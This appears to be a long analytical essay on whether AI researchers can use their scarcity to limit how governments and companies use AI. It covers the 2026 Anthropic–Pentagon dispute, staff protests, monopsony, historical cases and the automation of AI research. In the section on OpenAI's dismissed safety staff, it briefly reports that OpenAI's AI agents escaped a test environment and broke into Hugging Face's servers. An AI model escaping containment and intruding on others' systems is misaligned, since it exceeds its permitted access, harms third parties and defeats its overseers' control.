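In 2026 Anthropic itself, rather than its staff, tried to limit how the US government used its work. The company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and its terms barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Amodei refused two days later. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

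Limiting AI to "lawful" uses would still allow what is in practice mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about the analysis of data acquired in bulk.

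On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to move Anthropic's work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The government had previously used that label only for companies with ties to its adversaries. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day.

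Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth well under 1 per cent of the roughly $35 billion it earned in the year to September 2026. Hegseth's first order was far more dangerous, because it barred every military contractor, including some of Anthropic's largest customers, from doing any business with the company. He later narrowed the ban to the contractors' Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

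Amodei decided to refuse, and there is no sign that his staff had to push him. The case is therefore a strict test of whether AI expertise is scarce enough to give bargaining power, because Anthropic's managers and researchers wanted the same limits and could withhold the whole company's work. The Pentagon could buy from others, and by 1 May it had agreements covering eight other companies. Anthropic kept to its principles, but its refusal did not change the terms on which the military buys AI.

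AI companies are not perfect substitutes for one another, though. Hegseth himself thought that replacing Claude would take up to six months. Lovely wrote in May that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had made the government more dependent on the company than ever, and that both sides reportedly wanted to end the dispute. Yet the Pentagon was still defending the label in court that September.

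### A letter across two companies

Staff at other companies saw that the Pentagon could play their employers off against each other. In an online letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", 856 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI urged their managers to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The signatories were right that division was the problem, but they did not threaten a walkout. The count included no staff from Elon Musk's xAI, which also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

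At OpenAI the protest had some effect. Employees objected to the agreement, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that he said had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI has published only a small part of the text. Because customers were leaving at the same time, nobody can say how much of this the staff achieved.

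### Google signs

Google researcher Alex Turner based his campaign to stop the company from accepting the Pentagon's terms on the idea that a few people are very hard to replace. As he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because each team depends on a few stars. He thought ten such people might be enough, or perhaps just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

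Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, but he chose not to rely on senior people threatening to leave together. Google could have offered some of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would not know who was still committed, and each would doubt that leaving alone would achieve anything.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body with seven seats, two of them for the cloud division that sells to the government. The body could only advise, but if managers overruled it, all of Google's AI employees would learn of the decision in a yearly report. At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment.

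Staff pressure made Google look like a less reliable supplier. On 9 March Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that month that some Pentagon officials hesitated to depend on Google because of the brief and because the company had withdrawn from Maven in 2018. They feared it might back out again.

Google signed a contract with the Pentagon in late April, hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Google must also adjust any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants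 to do.

In 2018 Google had lost one contract by giving in to its staff. In 2026 giving in might also have brought it the treatment Anthropic had just received. Google also had less reason to fear its employees. Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their position and that since Maven Google had shut down internal mailing lists and a social network that people used to organise. In 2024 it had fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

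Turner resigned and did not take another job. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, since a serious threat should have won at least one binding limit. In August Dean left with three colleagues to found a company. Turner cites Dean's account that Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, and adds that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. Pichai's efforts suggest that Dean had leverage, but it is unknown whether it would have outweighed the threat of a supply-chain label.

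### A union vote and more resignations

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained the kind of promise that specialists can demand before they commit themselves. They turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, and Google agreed that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any human-level AI it built. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons from its published principles.

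In early May 2026 DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise, the first such vote at a frontier AI company. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology mainly intended to injure people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Organisers were considering protests and "research strikes" if Google declined. Strikers would stop work that might significantly improve Gemini but keep making small updates so that managers would not notice, according to a *Guardian* report that Lovely quotes.

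A hidden strike protects the strikers, but it puts pressure on an employer only if the employer knows that staff are holding work back. The union would have to announce the strike while concealing who was taking part. British law protects strikers only in disputes about matters such as their pay, conditions and duties, so a strike against a military contract might not qualify. The right to refuse a project on moral grounds fits the law much better, but it would not limit how Google's customers use its models, since the company could give the work to someone else.

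Some staff acted alone. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the April deal became public. She resigned in October, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She asked colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, had announced his resignation in June.

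These departures came one at a time, over half a year, after the company had signed the agreement. Google replied to Liguori and Kirsch by pointing to its contract reviews and its channels for employees' concerns, and the agreement stayed in place.

### Pressure over safety and pace

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government about the pace of automated AI research, made no requests of the companies. It drew 1,224 signatures within about a day of its publication on 28 July. By one count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff listed on LinkedIn, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. They included some of the people the companies would find hardest to replace, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

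OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Signers ran little risk and made no threat, so the petition shows little about their leverage. According to its text, the signers turned to the government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signers.

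Disagreeing with a company about its own conduct was riskier. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang.

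The two sides disagree about why the three were dismissed. OpenAI told reporters that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked it to remove that access. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found that neither side had published evidence that would settle the dispute.

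On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, to honour its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, and to let staff disagree openly. Because OpenAI had dismissed them, they could no longer withhold work, so their appeal depended on publicity and on the chance that it would worry their former colleagues. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments. OpenAI did not rehire them. The three also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals made it harder for the remaining staff to organise, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

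On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He had signed the petition in July, and the postponement fits his stated views, so it is not evidence that staff forced him to delay. It does show that a company can delay briefly without waiting for its competitors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the postponement would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

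### How strong the staff's position is

The table compares what each group asked for with what the other side could do if it refused. In the Anthropic case, the company was the supplier and the Pentagon the customer.

| Case | Demand | Threat | Alternative to giving in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Drop Project Maven | Resignations, some carried out | Keep the contract and face more protest | Google left; Palantir took over |
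| OpenAI, 2023 | Board resigns, Altman returns | About 700 staff move to Microsoft | A company with almost no staff | Altman returned within a week |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | No autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans | Withhold Claude | Buy from other companies | Pentagon replaced Anthropic |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | Refuse the same uses | No joint threat | Lose a few staff and some customers | Apology and promise to change the contract |
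| Google, early 2026 | Refuse or limit the Pentagon deal | No joint threat | Replace the few who left | Google signed without binding limits |
| DeepMind's British staff, 2026 | Ban on harmful uses, ethics body, right to refuse | Protests and research strikes | Rely on other staff | Pentagon deal still in force in October |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government tools to slow AI | None | Ignore the petition | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
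| Dismissed OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Monitoring, outside evaluators, open debate | None | Replace three people | OpenAI stood by the dismissals |

Only OpenAI's staff, in 2023, jointly threatened to leave when they had other jobs to go to, and they did so before the outcome was settled. No comparable group has made such a threat over how a model is used. The 2026 disputes show that appeals and scattered resignations were not enough to limit use once the government had made refusal damaging for companies, but they do not prove that scarce researchers lack the leverage to do so. Even a successful threat at Google would have left the Pentagon with several other suppliers, including xAI, which Turner expected to sign whatever Google did.

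Lovely argues that AI workers' power is near its peak because they are trying to automate AI research and, if they succeed, will lose their leverage before everyone else does. He thinks these workers can influence their employers' decisions about military contracts, but not about pursuing automation. Google's staff believe that their power has declined since 2018. Both could be right about different people. Thousands of ordinary employees won the Maven dispute, and layoffs have weakened employees like them, while the few who can lead the training of a frontier model have become more valuable. Those few may now be at their strongest, but they have not yet acted together to limit what a model is used for.

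## When the state is the only employer

Researchers who can lead the training of a frontier model have bargaining power partly because several companies want them. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. If a government merged the frontier companies, or closed all but one, a researcher who wanted to keep doing the same work would have no other employer to go to. According to Slashdot, Sam Altman wrote early in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think nationalisation likely "on the current trajectory".

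### Pay under a single buyer

Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony, a word that Joan Robinson brought into economics in 1933. In a labour market the buyer is an employer. A monopsonist that sets one rate of pay for everybody does best when it pays

w = MRP × ε / (1 + ε)

Here w is pay, and MRP, the marginal revenue product, is what the employer gains from the last person it hires. A weapons programme earns no revenue, so its MRP is whatever the government thinks that person's work is worth. The elasticity of labour supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work for that employer grows when pay rises by 1 per cent.

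Suppose 100 researchers earn 80 each and ε is 4. To attract one more, the employer has to raise everyone's pay by a quarter of 1 per cent, or 0.2. The new researcher therefore costs 80 in pay plus 20 in raises for the others. The employer will hire her only if her work is worth at least 100, so pay settles at 80 per cent of the value of the work. If ε is 1 and pay is 50, attracting one more researcher takes a raise of 0.5. She again costs 100, but half of that is raises for the others, and pay settles at 50 per cent of the value of the work. When many employers compete, ε is very large because a small pay cut drives nearly everyone away, so pay comes close to the full value of the work.

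An employer can have some of this power without being the only one, because people dislike moving house or starting again. The economists Douglas Staiger, Joanne Spetz and Ciaran Phibbs studied a change in nurses' pay at American veterans' hospitals and estimated that ε was only about 0.1 in the short run. The formula would then put pay at 9 per cent of a nurse's value, which is hard to believe. People have more time to respond in the long run, and the formula assumes that employers push pay as low as they can. Employers do not always do this, and a government might choose not to.

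### What quitting costs

The formula assumes that the employer announces its terms and people take them or leave them. Those terms can include how the employer uses their work. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, each worth 100 to it, who dislike a planned military use as much as they would a 5 per cent pay cut.

If ε is 4, about 200 of them leave. The employer was paying each of them 80 for work worth 100, so it loses 20 per departure, or about 4,000 in total. If ε is 1, only about 50 leave, but the employer was paying them 50 for the same work, so it loses 50 per departure, or about 2,500. Raising pay by 5 per cent would keep everyone and cost the same 4,000 or 2,500. Monopsony therefore makes each resignation more expensive but resignations much rarer, so the employer can override its staff at a lower total cost.

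These calculations assume that money can offset an objection, but some people would leave at any salary. They also lose more by leaving when the state is the only employer. A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1950 over the hydrogen bomb could teach physics, but could not design weapons for anyone else in the country. An AI researcher who left a state-run project would lose the colleagues and computers that frontier work requires, and much of her knowledge would be out of date within about a year. If she had joined to make the technology safer, she would also be giving up the work she came to do.

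Monopsony could help dissenters in one way. Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most go first. With only one employer, they would be more likely to stay, so that employer might have more objectors on its staff than a company in a competitive market, though each of them would have more to lose by speaking up.

### Hard to replace, or unable to leave

Monopsony is about what the specialist loses when she leaves, and replaceability about what the employer loses. The two can come apart.

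| | Could do the same work elsewhere | Could not do the same work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | OpenAI's staff in 2023, with Microsoft's offer in hand | American air traffic controllers in 1981 |
| Easy to replace | One of the many Google research engineers who, Alex Turner thought, could quit without the company caring | Oppenheimer as a government adviser in 1954 |

OpenAI's staff won because they could do great harm to their employer with little harm to themselves. The Google engineer can leave whenever she likes, but her leaving changes little. The controllers could hurt their employer badly, but only by giving up their profession. Oppenheimer had no such threat to make, and the government could shut him out with little harm to its work.

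The argument's first five premises imply that AI researchers will lose bargaining power as other people, or AI systems, learn to do their work. A state-run project would reduce the researchers' bargaining power even if their skills stayed just as scarce.

Researchers who want a say over how their work is used also have fewer useful alternatives than those who want higher pay. If several AI companies kept competing for staff while selling their best models only to the Pentagon, researchers could still use rival offers to negotiate higher salaries. But a researcher who objected to what the Pentagon did with the models would gain no more by moving to another of these companies than an objector at Los Alamos would have gained by moving to Livermore.

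### Three ways to get there

A government could take over the AI companies. Harris and Harris list outright nationalisation and research contracts among the possible arrangements. The merger that Aschenbrenner expects in Situational Awareness would end the competition for staff even if the researchers never became civil servants. The merged companies would have no need to agree not to recruit one another's employees, as Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe were accused of doing in a lawsuit they settled for $415 million in 2015.

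A president who wanted to seize the companies without their consent would need Congress's approval. In 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, which makes it even harder to confiscate the companies without compensation, as Ackerman proposes.

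If the state controlled the computing power, the companies would stay private but have nothing to train models on. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act similarly made the AEC the owner of all the country's fissile material, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Because no other employer had fissile material of its own, the AEC did not need to forbid anyone from hiring bomb designers.

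A law could require a licence for every training run above a certain size, and officials could grant licences to one developer and refuse the rest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly a licence requirement can affect a developer, when its rule on foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A training licence would affect researchers' jobs directly, whereas that rule covered who could use the models and left Anthropic's researchers free to join another company.

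### Powers over companies and over people

The law officials mention most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president order anyone capable of performing defence contracts to accept them and put them ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires. *Fortune*, as quoted by Slashdot, said that using the Act against Anthropic would have been a sort of soft nationalisation.

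The president's priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so he can tell a company to serve the Pentagon first but cannot use that power to make a researcher work for the company or stay there. The exclusion appears in the clause on priorities but not in the clause on allocation, to which Congress added "services" in 1991. A government lawyer might therefore argue that a researcher's labour is a service the president can allocate. A court would probably reject that argument, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude and Congress is unlikely to have protected employment contracts in one clause while leaving them unprotected in the next.

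The limits on claiming computing power are less clear. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Act to claim so much that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Act forbids the president to use these powers to control the general civilian market in a material unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs would otherwise cause "a significant dislocation" of that market. In late 2026 a president could make a fair case that advanced AI chips are scarce. The restriction mentions only materials, so it might not cover chips in a cloud company's data centre if they count as a "facility".

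The original Act also let the government requisition property, cap wages and settle labour disputes, but Congress let those three powers lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A state that wanted to be the sole employer of AI researchers would find those powers useful, and Congress could restore them. The remaining powers are temporary. A stopgap law of September 2026 extended the Act only until 11 December, and a bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend it by five years.

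Researchers who became federal employees would lose the right to strike. Section 7311 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Loyalty and striking* (2024), bars anyone who "participates in a strike, or asserts the right to strike" against the government from holding a federal job. A federal court ruled in 1969 that the government could not punish people merely for asserting the right, but the ban on striking stands. New employees must sign an affidavit within 60 days that they are not violating section 7311 (*5 USC 3333*), and violating it is a crime punishable by up to a year and a day in prison (*18 USC 1918*).

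Scientists could still resign, but if they all resigned on the same day to force a change of policy, a judge might call it a strike. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in 1968, when a teachers' union organised mass resignations.

Scientists at a contractor-run laboratory would have more rights than civil servants. The physicists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California, so the ban on federal strikes did not cover them. Private contractors' staff can generally strike unless they have signed that right away, though the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets the president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. Truman first used this power in March 1948, in a dispute at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory. A contractor can also pay more than the government does. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while an ordinary employee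 at Anthropic costs the company more than half of that every month. A government that wanted to keep today's researchers would therefore have a strong reason to choose a contractor.

Whichever form it chose, the government would still decide who could see the work.

### The air traffic controllers

In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed almost all civilian air traffic controllers in the United States. Their union, PATCO, wanted a $10,000 raise for every controller, a 32-hour week and better pensions. On 3 August nearly 13,000 of them walked out. President Reagan read out the oath they had signed not to strike and gave them 48 hours to return. He dismissed the more than 11,000 who did not and barred them from working for the FAA again.

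The FAA had prepared for the strike. About 3,000 supervisors went back to the radar screens, alongside some 900 military controllers and the civilian controllers who had refused to strike. It spaced aircraft further apart and told airlines to cut their peak-hour schedules at the busiest airports by half. About half the normal flights operated at first, and roughly three quarters did within a week or so.

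Reagan put the cost of the union's demands at $681 million, 17 times what the union's negotiators had accepted in June. The airlines estimated that the strike was costing them around $30 million a day, so their losses would exceed the cost of those demands in a little over three weeks. The FAA then had to train thousands of new controllers, each of whom took about three years to train. It had expected staffing to recover in two years, but the recovery took closer to ten.

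The controllers were hard to replace, acted together, and did serious damage, but they still lost the strike and their jobs. This was partly because the strike was illegal and the government could keep a reduced service running. Much of the harm fell on airlines and passengers, and Reagan was also concerned about the example that giving in would set for every other federal union. The controllers had almost nowhere else to use their skills, so most of them had risked their careers by striking. President Clinton lifted the ban on rehiring them in 1993, and by 2006 the FAA had rehired about 850.

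The controllers wanted better terms, and a government might give way more easily on pay than on what a weapon is for. Losing staff might also hurt an AI project more than it hurt air traffic control. An airport can handle half as many flights, and those flights are as good as before, but a research team that loses most of its senior people may produce no new model for a while. If a rival country were close behind, a year's delay could matter more to the government than a decade of crowded control towers did.

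### Shutting out Oppenheimer

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the GAC and was only a consultant to the AEC. That November William Borden, formerly Senator McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. On 21 December Strauss, who now chaired the AEC, told Oppenheimer that he could resign quietly or face charges. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

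Kenneth Nichols's letter of charges listed Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives and his changing accounts of a wartime approach by a would-be spy. It also accused him of persuading other scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb. In the spring of 1954 a three-man board found him loyal but advised, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority complained about his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners voted four to one against restoring his clearance, but said they were judging his character and associations, not his advice of 1949. Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the wartime project, dissented.

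The government withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance the day before his contract was due to expire. As Rabi told the hearing, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Letting the contract lapse would have lost him one client. Withdrawing the clearance shut him out of both weapons laboratories, the armed services' advisory boards and any company with secret nuclear work, because all of them needed the same government's permission. A state that controls this permission can act as the only employer even when it formally employs nobody directly.

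The AEC lost little by revoking Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nearly 500 people at Los Alamos signed a protest, but the laboratory kept working. Many physicists stopped speaking to Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. It is difficult to know how many advisers softened their opinions afterwards, since people rarely say when they are being careful. Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision.

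A modern researcher would have few legal defences. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the merits of a decision to refuse one. In a state-run AI project that required clearances, officials could therefore remove a dissenter without having to show that she had done her job badly.

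### Restrictions on leaving

Secrecy duties continue after a job ends. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his contract required. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it. Former staff of American intelligence agencies who held certain posts also face a 30-month ban on some work for foreign governments, and a longer ban for countries such as China and Russia. Congress could apply similar rules to the staff of an AI project.

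Export controls can reach people who never held a clearance. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines for these factories, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule for training frontier models would stop American researchers from using their skills abroad while leaving them free to travel.

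Chinese AI staff have reportedly faced more direct limits. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affected. China's government is not the sole employer either. Limits on travel narrow the choice of employers, but DeepSeek's staff can still move to Alibaba or ByteDance.

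Preventing scientists from leaving a country can also backfire. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance that Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, needed for his work, because it suspected he was a communist. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him, then kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would become outdated. They let him go in 1955, during talks over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

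### What would still hold a sole employer back

If the state were the only employer building frontier models, people who understand machine learning could still build smaller models, or work in finance, medicine or a university. Aschenbrenner himself expects private companies to return to civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed. These jobs pay well, so the state could not cut salaries very far. But they would do little to help a researcher who wants a say over the frontier model, because she would be leaving the only place building it.

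Foreign employers could offer frontier work if they had the computers. They would appeal most to the many researchers who are not American citizens, some of whom the project would refuse to clear. Britain, France and Canada have strong AI researchers, but as of late 2026 none has a company that matches the American leaders. A government could try to block this option by agreement with its allies, or by extending the 2022 chip rule.

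Money already earned may protect researchers better than another job. Someone with $20 million can draw $800,000 a year from it, at 4 per cent, without working. Because she doesn't need a salary, a threat to cut her pay would not hold her, a raise would do little to keep her, and she can leave over a use she dislikes only mildly. Anthropic's planned share sale would put more researchers in this position. If the state took over the company at a low price before they sold their shares, they could lose much of their wealth. Federal employees also need a waiver to work on matters that affect their own investments, so some researchers would have to sell their AI shares before they could start.

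The state also needs people who want to do the work, because managers can count the hours a researcher spends in a secure building but cannot tell whether she has kept her best idea to herself. This protected people in the Soviet Union less than one might hope. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber, one of the best Soviet aircraft of the war, as a prisoner in a secret police design bureau. He was working on a familiar kind of problem, with his freedom as the reward. But even Stalin did not rely on fear alone. After the 1949 atomic test, he gave the leading bomb scientists cars, country houses and prizes.

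But a government that needs willing experts does not need every expert to be willing. Suppose 200 citizens could lead a large training run and a state project needed 50 of them. The project could lose 150 to conscience, retirement and foreign offers and still fill its posts, though probably not with the best people.

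## When AI does the research

A state project that needs 50 willing experts today might need five once AI systems do most of the research, and none once they do all of it. The second half of premise 4 is that AI can already do part of the work. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI models. Frontier companies now give much of this work to agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

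### How AI differs from a trained successor

Livermore needed about three years to build a staff that could design a working bomb, and each new designer needed up to ten years of working with experienced ones. A company has to train an AI model only once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow, each starting with the same skills.

The company also does not need to persuade the model to do the work. Bradbury could not persuade Feynman to work on the hydrogen bomb, but an AI agent has no other job offer and no salary to negotiate. In the bargaining formula, the employer keeps everything the agent adds, less the cost of running it. Models sometimes refuse requests, but the developer can retrain those that do.

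Whoever controls the model and the computers therefore controls the labour. A researcher who resigns keeps her own skill but loses the agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. A competitor could give her similar help, but a university probably could not, so her options outside the frontier companies get worse as the agents improve. Governments can also cut off this labour, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two of the company's models.

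Agents are also picking up some of the kind of tacit knowledge that made weapons designers hard to replace. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's own research systems, which newcomers used to learn by asking more experienced colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

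### What the companies have measured

Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The share had been above 80 per cent in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This measure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer spent a day working out what to test and ten minutes having Claude write the program, the program would still count as Claude's.

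A second Anthropic figure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, comes closer to measuring replaceability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is still far below the share of the code that Claude writes, which is nearly all of it. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people supervised what Claude led.

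OpenAI announced in September that it had met a goal set a year earlier by building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as three days of research output. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

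The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The doubling is uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks put it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

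The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people, according to the summary by Globaia, a research organisation. METR did not find that Claude could work without the researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Researchers had expected roughly this sequence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, conducted in August and September 2025. Many described three stages, in which AI first speeds up each researcher, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. One professor predicted that at the last stage people will slow the work down, and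 that companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means." Judging by the figures from 2026, the leading companies are somewhere in the second stage.

Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were not a random sample, since 182 people were invited and many of those who accepted had published on the subject or been recommended by other participants. Participants at universities were more likely than those at frontier companies to doubt that progress would become explosive.

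Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best research systems for themselves, partly because selling them helps competitors and partly because computing power is scarce. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would take $1 million in researchers' salaries. If companies do keep these systems to themselves, researchers who leave will find it even harder to work at the frontier elsewhere.

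### If the people leave

These measurements show how much AI does while people direct it. To estimate what an employer would lose if those people left, we also need to know how well AI could replace them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If human work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI work, the employer uses σ per cent more AI work for each unit of human work. The two are close substitutes if σ is high, and complements, like a pilot and an aircraft, if it is below 1.

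A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution is

Y = [s × H^r + (1 − s) × A^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

H is human work, A is AI work and Y is research output, each measured so that today's amount is 1. The share of the output's value that comes from human work today is s.

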